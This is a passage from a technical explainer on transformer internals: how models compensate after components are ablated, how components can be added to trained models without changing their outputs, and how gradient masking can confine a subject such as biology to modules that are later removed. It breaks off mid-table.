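Ahmad and colleagues found that the scale accounted for much less of the change, at most 4.5% in the neurons they checked. However, they replaced activations with values from an opposite statement, which, unlike deletion, does not usually shorten the stream. They expect rescaling to matter more when a component is deleted.

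### Backup heads and backup layers

The remaining self-repair comes from components that write something different after the ablation. The best-known case occurs when GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and raise its score. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing all three lowers the margin between the two names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up most of the difference by raising their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

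To check that this response matters, the same paper removes the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The margin then falls by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

Ablating heads one at a time barely identifies the backups, scoring 0.60 at ranking them above other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method scores 0.94. It ablates each of the other heads twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the name movers are gone. Removing three other heads that caused similar damage, instead of the name movers, gave a score of only about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

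The method works less well outside this circuit. In twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair the head performed.

Whole layers can compensate too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a person plays. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced one layer's attention write with its writes from 15 other prompts. In their examples, when they ablated attention layer 18, the direct contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

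Some later MLPs had been lowering the score of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the changes in later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, one of these middle layers, a linear fit to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this compensation. Attention contributed more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

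The earliest layers showed the opposite of self-repair. They had almost no direct effect on the output, but ablating them changed it a lot because many later components use what they write.

### Components that stop erasing

The MLP response can occur even if no other component takes over the removed component's function. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If we remove the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

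"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" traced self-repair to single neurons by ablating a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. On most of the tokens with the strongest repair, the neuron that contributed most had been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered the score less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest response restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases.

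However, the responsible neurons differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a final MLP change their contributions by small amounts, many of which cancel out.

Attention heads can erase as well. A copy-suppression head attends to a word that the model is about to predict and lowers its score. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the release of this suppression from other forms of repair. They used the same kind of name task and zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. Their accounting is exact:

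$$\text{loss at the output} = D-R-B-N.$$

$D$ is the removed direct contribution at the original scale, $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other components, and $N$ is the change due to the final normalisation. Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression ($R$) accounted for 0.32 and other components ($B$) for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for the normalisation ($N$).

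The remaining parts compensated less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that had contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's margin. In the 410-million-parameter model, the remaining parts overcompensated, and the margin rose by about 0.05. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally lower the margin by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so the smaller model has more suppression to release.

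The larger model's backup heads still respond. In one test, removing a contribution of 0.85 lowered the model's margin by 0.58. The margin fell by 0.88 when the researchers prevented selected backup heads from changing their writes, and by 1.02 when they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed. Yet the other attention heads together restored a net of only 0.07. Responses in opposite directions may cancel, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

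Rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads gave similar results. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. A component that seems safe to remove or compress in a small model may therefore be less safe to remove or compress in a large one. However, the trend comes from one artificial task and may not hold for other capabilities.

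### Why would a trained model compensate?

Nobody ablates a model's components in normal use, so the ability to keep working without them seems like a waste of parameters. The researchers who first described backup heads suspected that dropout was the cause, because it encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general cause, because their model was trained without dropout. They suggest that training might sometimes break components by accident and so favour networks that can keep working without them, but they call this a conjecture.

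Ahmad and colleagues think that components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already opposing it, and that deleting it ends this opposition without triggering any reaction. A backup that switches on could look the same after a single deletion, so they changed the signal in steps. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then tested 81 later neurons and other fixed directions, chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth.

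For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two further doses with a typical error of 9% of the response range. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line gives a contribution of −0.85 logits in an ordinary run, −0.20 when the signal is removed and +0.46 when it is reversed. Removing the signal makes the neuron look 0.65 logits more helpful, although its contribution still follows the same line. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, and all seven were opponents.

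This is good evidence that apparent repair doesn't need a switch that detects damage. It explains how the response works but not why training produces so much opposition. The opposition may help calibrate the output. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does, so later suppression might correct an overshoot. Suppression and overshoot also developed broadly together during training, though the researchers have not shown that one causes the other.

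Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. If an early head fails to do a task, the stream still carries the signal that the task needs doing, and a later head with the same ability does it. Some heads behave this way. When Rushing and Nanda added one head's output to its own input in GPT-2 medium, the head contributed less, as if the task were already finished. Backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. But induction heads, which continue repeated passages, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't apply to every task.

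*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports a similar effect between neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two thirds of the model tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, and the average cosine between the two writes is about −0.2. When the paper weakened the earlier write in the next layer's input, the cancellation shrank nearly in proportion. When the write was removed, some layers wrote partly in its direction. Perhaps layers write several candidate features and the next layer deletes the wrong ones, but the paper doesn't test this. This cancellation can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 repairs itself but lacks the pattern.

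These accounts are compatible, because a later head that reduces the remaining error would also respond in proportion to the signal, as in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues. In each account, compensation is a by-product of ordinary processing, and the evidence favours this explanation over a dedicated safety mechanism.

Models can also handle kinds of input damage that were absent from their training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models on clean number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The models often still continued the sequences correctly. Disabling half or all of the heads in any one layer had little effect on this ability on average. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also answered many questions correctly when words were deleted or misspelled.

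Garg and Beck distinguish robustness to corrupted text from self-repair after an ablation. The mechanisms may well differ, since a corrupted text still contains clues in its undamaged words. Their results show that training on clean data alone can produce robustness as a side effect, and that training on corrupted data can increase it. A small model's accuracy originally fell to half when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After they fine-tuned it on moderately corrupted sequences, its accuracy didn't fall that far until 90% were corrupted.

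### Removals that improve a task

If a component opposes the right answer, removing it should help. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads like this in three instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* For each task, they zero-ablated every head separately, kept the ten whose removal gave the best results, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and tested it on another, without further training.

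Accuracy improved in all twelve pairings of a model with a task:

| Model | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 70.4% → 83.5% | 82.6% → 84.9% | 75.8% → 77.1% | 50.4% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.5% → 90.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 60.4% → 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 68.0% → 74.3% | 78.7% → 81.3% | 71.6% → 73.8% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

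The 13-point gain in arithmetic is too large to be chance. Some of the other gains are small, such as 14 more correct answers out of 1,000 for Qwen in arithmetic, but it would be surprising for all twelve to be positive by luck on questions not used in the selection.

Nguyen and colleagues explain how successful training could produce a harmful head. In their simplified model, two tasks share an input feature. One task should ignore the feature and the other should multiply it by $a$. Training on both tasks leads to a compromise, multiplying by $a/2$, which a single head can store. With $a=2$ and a feature that is always 1 or −1, each task then has a squared error of 1. Removing the head reduces the first task's error to 0 but raises the second's to 4, so the head was useful overall even though it harmed the first task.

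They don't claim that the heads in the real models work this way, but it is plausible. If so, anyone who removes a head to improve arithmetic should check whether anything else gets worse.

### What an ablation score can and cannot say

An ablation score measures exactly how much a given metric changes, on given texts, when what one component writes to the residual stream is replaced in a particular way and the rest of the network responds freely. This is the right quantity for someone who plans to delete the component, and self-repair is not an error in it. But people go wrong when they read the score as the component's importance in a normal run.

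A component may score near zero because it does nothing, because it writes nearly the same vector on every text (if the ablation inserts the mean), or because other parts compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that activations, gradients and individual ablation effects can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. We can then tell them apart only by removing something else first. So we can't predict the effect of removing several components by adding up their individual scores, as the name movers and their backups show.

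A high score also has two possible explanations. The component may supply information that the task needs, or later layers may depend on a constant part of its output and fail without it. If mean ablation does much less damage than zero ablation, the second explanation is more likely.

Further runs that hold some later writes or the final scale fixed can help separate these cases and show where the repair happens. These checks matter less when the goal is only to find the main components behind a behaviour. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is very unevenly distributed, so an important component's score usually still stands out even after self-repair has reduced it by a large fraction. Components near the cut-off and those with a complete backup are the most likely to be misclassified.

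## How can a component be added without disturbing a trained model?

A new component can be added to a trained model without changing any outputs if the component's output weights start at zero, because setting those weights to zero is equivalent to removing the component. Researchers call this kind of enlargement function-preserving, although the function is preserved only until training moves the new output weights away from zero.

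### Which weights must start at zero

Gesmundo and Maile describe six ways to enlarge a transformer and prove that each leaves the model's outputs unchanged under the conditions below. Here $k$ is the length of a head's queries and keys, $d$ is the width of the residual stream, and primes mark the new sizes.

| Enlargement | New weights that start at zero | Correction to old weights |
|---|---|---|
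| More MLP neurons | Their rows of $W_2$ | None |
| More attention heads | Their rows of $W_O$ | None |
| Longer values in each head | The added rows of $W_O$ | None |
| Longer queries and keys | The added key weights | Multiply key weights by $\sqrt{k'/k}$ |
| A new layer | All of $W_O$, $W_2$ and $b_2$ | None |
| A wider stream | Everything that writes to the new coordinates | Multiply gains by $\sqrt{d/d'}$ |

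All other new weights can have any values. Longer queries and keys need a correction because attention divides their dot products by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is their length. Lengthening them from 64 numbers to 128 would shrink every attention score by a factor of 1.41, so the old key weights must grow by the same factor. Widening the stream causes a similar problem in the normalisation.

A model's outputs can stay identical to the last bit when a component is added. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, inserted new layers into a running model and found no differences in the 1,600 logits compared before and after. The only exception, in theory, is that adding zero turns a stored "negative zero" into an ordinary zero, which is harmless.

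### How zero weights begin to learn

Suppose a new neuron has activation $a$ and output row $w$, so it writes $a\,w$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the stream at that token. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = g\cdot w.$$

When the output row $w$ is zero, its gradient $a\,g$ is still nonzero as long as the neuron is active, so the first step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $w$ to $-\eta\,a\,g$. The input weights don't change in that step, because they affect the loss only through $a$, whose gradient $g\cdot w$ is zero. They start to change in the second step, when $w$ is no longer zero. An attention head behaves the same way, with its internal result $z$ in place of $a$.

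In the four-number example, suppose the new neuron has an activation of 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient at the stream is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). After one step, the output row is (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02). The gradient on the activation is now −0.008 instead of 0, so training starts to raise the activation.

If the activation is zero as well, the neuron never learns. This keeps a removed neuron from coming back, but it is a mistake in a new neuron. A ReLU neuron that is off at every token has the same problem. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) also warns that new layers made entirely of zeros can't train.

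An alternative to zero output weights is a gate, a learned number $\alpha$ that multiplies the new layer's output and starts at zero. The layer's weights start at random or copied values. Training changes the gate at the first step and the layer's weights from the second step onward. Khemais proves that combining a zero gate with zero output weights blocks all learning, because each makes the other's gradient zero. In a test of this combination, the gradients stayed at exactly zero for all 600 steps.

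Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, used gates to add 36 layers to a 12-layer model, increasing it from 253 million to 857 million parameters. Of the 604 million new parameters, only the 36 gates received a gradient at the first training step.

### LoRA

The commonest use of a zero start is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

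$$xW \;\to\; xW + xAB.$$

$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $AB$ is zero and the model starts out unchanged. Lok lists this as a use of the same principle outside model growth. Training changes $B$ at the first step and $A$ from the second, just as it changes a neuron's output row before its input weights. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix $W$ and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 weights, 1.6% as many as $W$.

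When LoRA modifies an output projection, each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ act like a neuron without an activation function. The column's dot product with the projection's input scales the row, which is then added to the residual stream. When LoRA modifies query weights, it changes which tokens the head attends to but adds no vector of its own to the stream. In both cases, one can add $AB$ to $W$ after training, so the model is no larger than the original.

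### Copies instead of zeros

A new neuron with random input weights responds to nothing in particular, so it has to learn what to detect. Copying an existing component gives the new one useful inner weights from the start. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026), which enlarges image models, gives a new head the query, key and value weights of an existing head and sets its output rows to zero, so the new head writes nothing at first but already has a working attention pattern.

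Another method lets the copy write to the residual stream immediately and reduces the original's output to compensate. In the example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output row of (1, −1, 1, −1) can become two neurons with the same input weights and output rows of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Together they still write (2, −2, 2, −2). *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) does this with whole attention heads. It copies the query, key and value weights unchanged, which preserves the attention weights, and divides the output weights by the number of copies.

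Identical copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the model gains nothing from having two. Adding random noise separates them but changes the model's outputs. *LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) avoids the noise by splitting the output row unequally between the copies, for example into 30% and 70%. The gradient on a neuron's activation is $g\cdot w$, so the copy with the larger share gets a larger gradient on its input weights, and the copies' weights diverge.

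LEMON also builds new layers from pairs of copied neurons with opposite output rows, such as (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). Their outputs cancel, so the layer initially adds nothing. But neither row is zero, so the input weights can start learning at the first training step.

Some methods accept a small disturbance. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) duplicates whole layers in pre-norm models without any correction and reports that the output changes little. This is probably because the vector each layer adds is usually small compared with the residual stream. *Scaling depth capacity* finds that random or copied layers work best when growing a model from zero or one layer. But such a model has learned little that new layers could disrupt, so the result is weak evidence about fully trained models.

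### Widening the residual stream

Adding heads or neurons doesn't change the stream's width. Widening the stream is harder, because normalisation averages over all its coordinates, including those that are zero. If we pad (2, 2, −2, −2) with four zeros, the sum of squares is still 16, but RMSNorm now divides it by 8 instead of 4. The root mean square falls from 2 to 1.414, so the original entries of the normalised copy grow from 1 to 1.414 in size, and every later component would receive inputs 41% too large.

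Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the old gains by $\sqrt{d/d'}$, which is 0.707 here. The new coordinates stay at zero because all the weights that write to them start at zero. The weights that read from the new coordinates multiply only zeros, so they can have any values. Their model has no normalisation before the unembedding. Current models do, and its gain must be multiplied by the same factor.

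They leave out epsilon. LEMON's version for RMSNorm also multiplies epsilon by $d/d'$, which makes the result exact. The difference is usually negligible, but if a model's width doubled and a token's scale was only 0.02, an uncorrected epsilon of 0.00001 would make the readings about 1.2% too weak.

Padding with zeros works for LayerNorm only if the stream's mean is zero. Padding (3, 3, −1, −1) with zeros lowers its mean from 1 to 0.5, which changes the ratios between the centred entries, so no common factor can restore them. LEMON instead pads with the vector's mean, giving (3, 3, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Centring turns this into (2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the gain correction then restores the first four entries to their original normalised scale.

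To keep this padding correct in every layer, LEMON extends each row of an output projection with the row's own mean. For example, the row (2, 0, 2, 0) becomes (2, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). One could also first fold the centring into the weights, as Jiang and colleagues do, so that the stream's mean is always zero and padding with zeros works.

When the new width is at least twice the old one, LEMON fills as much of it as possible with copies of the old vector. Doubling (2, 2, −2, −2) gives (2, 2, −2, −2, 2, 2, −2, −2), whose root mean square is still 2, so the gain needs no correction. Components that read the stream must split their input weights between the two copies. *Successive Capacity Growth* copies only 64 coordinates of the stream when it adds a head. This generally changes LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation, so setting the head's output rows to zero isn't enough to preserve the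 model's function.

The choice between empty and full coordinates also matters later. If training fills the four empty coordinates with values of about 2, the root mean square returns to about 2. Unless the gains or input weights have also adapted, the factor of 0.707 still in the gains makes later components read the old content 29% too weakly.

#### Other placements of the normalisation

In a model with output norms, setting a new layer's output weights to zero keeps it from adding anything to the stream for only one training step. Suppose the layer consists of the neuron from the earlier example and writes (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04) after that step. The output norm divides this by 0.04 and, with gains of 1, adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to the stream. LEMON therefore sets the gains and biases of the new layer's output norm to zero, so that the layer's contribution can grow gradually.

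For post-norm models, LEMON relies on the fact that normalising a vector twice gives the same result as normalising it once. Its formula puts the silent new step before the old one, but this changes the old step's input unless that input is already normalised. Putting the new step after the old one works if the new step takes over the old step's gains and biases, and the old step's gains are then set to 1 and its biases to 0.

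### What happens as the new writes grow

After its first training step, the neuron in the example writes (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, −0.04). This write is at right angles to the stream, so the scale rises only from 2 to 2.0004. The reading of $u$ rises from 0 to 0.02, while the reading of $w$ falls by 0.02%. The new signal grows in proportion to the write's length, but the rescaling grows with the square of that length. A short write can therefore become useful before it noticeably weakens the other readings.

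Lengthening the final stream doesn't change the loss, so in the last MLP the gradient at a single token is always perpendicular to the stream. But an update averages the gradients of many tokens, so the write at any one token can still have a part along the stream. That part changes the LayerNorm scale in proportion to the part's length.

The number of new neurons matters more. At a given token, each new output row first moves to $-\eta\,a_j\,g$, so together the neurons write

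$$-\eta\,\Big(\sum_j a_j^2\Big)\,g.$$

The squares can't cancel, so all the neurons push the stream in the same direction. After one step, a hundred neurons like the one in the example would together write (4, −4, 4, −4). The scale would rise to 4.47, and the reading of $w$ would fall by 55%. Training on many tokens at once makes their outputs less aligned, but a large silent addition still needs a small learning rate at first.

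Wang and colleagues enlarged an image classifier from 6 layers and a width of 512 to 12 layers and a width of 768. The enlargement was exact, but accuracy still fell early in training, while the learning rate was warming up. The test doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of changes to the old ones. Lower learning rates reduced the drop but also lowered final accuracy. With the usual maximum learning rate and a faster decay, the enlarged model needed 130 passes through the data to match a large model trained from scratch for 300. This 57% reduction doesn't count the training of the small model.

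#### Keeping the scale steady

In *SPARKLING*, a ByteDance study, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that enlarging a model should preserve the usual size of each layer's write relative to the stream, even if it changes the outputs at first. Doubling an MLP's neurons makes its total write 1.41 times as long if the new neurons write independently of the old ones, so their method multiplies all output rows, old and new, by 0.707. If the new neurons are exact copies, the factor is 0.5, which also leaves the MLP's output unchanged.

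They apply the factor of 0.707 even when the new neurons start with zero weights. The MLP's output therefore starts at 71% of its old size, and the new neurons can make up the difference as they learn. In their tests, the ratio of the MLP's output size to its input size soon returned towards its old value. Without the factor, the ratio drifted away and didn't return, even though the MLP's output had initially matched the original exactly.

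The main experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 64 small MLPs and sends every token through 8 of them. The model had 2.5 billion parameters and used 0.5 billion per token. Yu and colleagues widened it halfway through a training run of 200 billion tokens.

The scale correction itself helped only slightly. For new neurons with zero up weights and copied output rows, it lowered the final loss from 2.3165 to 2.3157. Another random seed might reverse such a small difference, although the correction helped in all five combinations of starting weights tested.

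Separating identical copies made a larger difference. Yu and colleagues discarded the optimiser's record of past gradients for the copies but kept it for the originals, and briefly raised the copies' learning rate by up to 30%. With the scale correction already in place, this lowered the final loss from 2.3276 to 2.3153. The full results, for models that had all seen the same number of tokens, were:

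| Doubled part | Loss, wide from the start | Loss, copies kept identical | Loss, full method | Compute saved by full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per expert | 2.3096 | 2.3276 | 2.3153 | 20% |
| Stream width | 2.2795 | 2.3082 | 2.2933 | 25% |
| Both | 2.2225 | 2.2615 | 2.2415 | 35% |

The widened models had a higher loss than models that were wide from the start, but they used less compute. With equal compute, doubling the neurons per expert gave a loss 0.0163 lower than training the wide model from scratch.

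The widened models also scored 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points higher on average over twelve tasks, but much of this gain came from arithmetic. For the wider stream, arithmetic accounts for 0.62 of the 0.67 points, so the evidence for a general advantage is weak.

Minimizing the initial disturbance did not always give the lowest final loss. With random input weights, copying the output rows disturbed the model more at first than setting them to zero, but led to a lower loss. Under the full method, three different sets of starting weights ended with losses within 0.002 of one another. After another 100 billion tokens of training, the starting weights hardly mattered, though they may matter more in a short fine-tuning run.

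### Does a gentle start protect old abilities?

Fine-tuning is often meant to add a skill without losing others. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) copied every MLP neuron in Gemma3-1B and halved the output rows of both the originals and the copies. They then trained only the copies, which had about 60% as many parameters as the original model. The new tasks were translation, science questions, entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and mathematics. They measured forgetting with WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers per question.

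The enlarged model roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning on most new tasks and kept nearly all its accuracy on WinoGrande. Copying neurons in only nine or ten layers worked about as well. In mathematics, training all the MLP input weights, old and new, gave better results but caused some forgetting as more layers grew.

Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced WinoGrande accuracy to almost zero. Guessing would give about 50%, and the scoring required an exact match, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format. That is still a failure, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to do commonsense reasoning.

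Adila and colleagues say that their copies outperform zero initialisation, but their zero-initialised baseline adds whole new layers rather than neurons within existing MLPs. This baseline learned the new task less well when all weights were trainable. When the original weights were frozen, it forgot more as the number of new layers increased. The new layers must have learned to cause that forgetting, so their weights can't all have started at zero. The experiment favours copied neurons over zero-initialised layers, but it doesn't show whether copied neurons are better than new neurons with zero output rows.

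Lok's experiments also show that a model can forget even when its original weights are frozen and the added layers initially leave its output unchanged. The 36 added layers started as copies of the original layers behind zero gates, so the enlarged model's logits matched the original's exactly. Lok then trained only the new layers, on books and on computer code. Perplexity on the original Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 481 because the new layers changed the residual stream that reached the unembedding.

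Setting the 36 gates back to zero would restore the original perplexity, because the remaining weights never changed. To restore the model that Adila and colleagues enlarged, one would have to delete the trained copies and double the output rows of the original neurons, which now write at half strength.

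## Can a capability be placed in added components and removed with them?

Setting a component's output weights to zero removes exactly what it wrote to the residual stream, but it removes a capability only if training put the capability in that component and the rest of the model learned to work without it. Ordinary training guarantees neither, because any text can change any weight. Some newer methods therefore choose where the capability will go before training starts and control which text can change which weights.

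Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the basic technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The model makes its prediction as usual, but masks then multiply the gradients by factors, often one or zero, that depend on the text. Each text changes only the parts of the network where its mask is not zero. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they used these masks to direct learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

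Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it briefly on two virology documents. Afterwards, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology text but only 0.03 above on web text. Since so little training restored nearly all of the model's performance on web text, it probably still had its general knowledge, and its layers only had to adjust to a residual stream without the deleted neurons' outputs.

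### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues try to meet both conditions during training, using a method they call selective gradient masking. They reserve some heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups. With biology as the subject, the rules are:

| Text | Reserved components | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Active | Reserved only |
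| Unlabelled | Active | All |
| Labelled as another subject | Set to zero | All except the reserved ones |

On biology text, the whole model can contribute to predictions, but training updates only the reserved weights, so what the model learns from that text is stored in them. On text labelled as another subject, the reserved components add nothing to the residual stream. Every later layer then receives the same stream, with the same normalisation scale, as it will after the removal, and training fits its weights to that input. After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

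Their masks act on the gradients of weights, whereas the older method of Cloud and colleagues masks the gradients of activations. A neuron's output row has the gradient $a\,g$, the neuron's activation times the gradient at the stream. Masking the activation's gradient changes neither factor, so biology text could still alter the output rows of ordinary neurons. It also interrupts the gradients on their way to earlier layers, which disrupts training more than masking weight gradients does.

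#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main test used a model with 254 million parameters and 16 layers. Shilov and colleagues trained it on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. They reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They put 10% of the non-biology articles in the group for which the model runs without the reserved components, and treated the other 90% as unlabelled.

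For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the training compute, and a negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
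|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out biology | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also leave out related subjects | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, probably because articles on other subjects contain some biology too. The filtered models used the saved training steps for general text and improved on general subjects, while the masked model performed on them as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute (the paper also gives this figure as 6%). On related subjects, the masked model lost much more than the model that skipped only the biology articles. Some of that loss is biology in medical articles, but some is presumably knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

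Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The model that had skipped only biology articles needed 85 million. An ordinary model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted text, needed only 13 million, so most of its biology knowledge had survived.

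Unlike the pruning experiment on place names, this one compares the masked model with filtered models. However, the masked model also started with worse general knowledge, which could slow its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues used filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was about as high as the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the filtered model that had skipped only biology articles. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been suppressed rather than removed.

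#### Weak biology before the removal

A developer might want to keep the full model for trusted users and give everyone else the reduced one. The default settings are poor for this purpose because the full model was weak at biology even before the reserved components were removed, with a compute penalty of 85%. Two likely reasons are that the reserved part is small and that the ordinary components never learn from labelled biology articles, so they have little chance to learn to use what the reserved components write about biology.

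A looser version used 256 reserved neurons per layer and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP's output projection. It also ran 25% of the articles on general subjects without the reserved components, instead of 10%. The penalty on biology was 30% before the removal and 88% after it. This version was better at biology before the removal, but it also kept more of that ability afterward. Because several settings changed together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

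### Several modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the approach to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately. The work comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of neurons to every MLP for each sensitive subject. The MLP's write is then

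$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP and each other $E_i$ is the module for one subject. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the module runs and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_1$ is always 1. Setting a module's switch to 0 has the same effect on the stream as zeroing its output rows. With four subjects, one trained model has 16 possible configurations.

The core consists of everything outside the modules, including the attention heads, the embeddings and the gains of the normalisations. Roland and colleagues train from random starting weights, so they don't need to start the modules' output rows at zero. Two probabilities control the training:

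| Text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ | Everything that runs |
| Sensitive subject $i$ | Core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always, core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

The core runs on all text, so a module only has to add what the core doesn't supply. An older design, DEMix, gives each subject its own MLP without a shared one. It did badly in the same tests because each small MLP had to learn basic language from a limited amount of text.

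The second probability, $p_{\text{as}}$, sets how much of a sensitive subject the core may learn. Roland and colleagues varied it in 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories with topic labels. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. As $p_{\text{as}}$ went from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics with an active module. But it also rose on removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89, because the core had learned more about them.

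### Learning to work with and without a module

The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the core robustness setting. It determines how often the core processes general text while some module is also writing to the stream. Its effect in the story models is the best available evidence that the rest of a network adapts to the writes present in training:

| $p_{\text{cr}}$ | General text, modules removed | General text, one module active |
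|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | About 0.93 | About 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.79 | Not stated |

If modules never run on general text in training, switching one on disturbs the core. If a module always runs, the core comes to depend on it. If it runs only some of the time, the model works about equally well with the module on or off, but in neither case as well as a core that specialises in running alone.

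Normalisation alone could produce this pattern, as the four-number example shows. The added neuron writes at right angles to $w$, yet adding it lowers the reading of $w$ from 1 to 0.707. Suppose a later component should output 1 in both cases and can only multiply its reading by a learned factor $k$.

| Training | Best $k$ | Output without the neuron | Output with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always without the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
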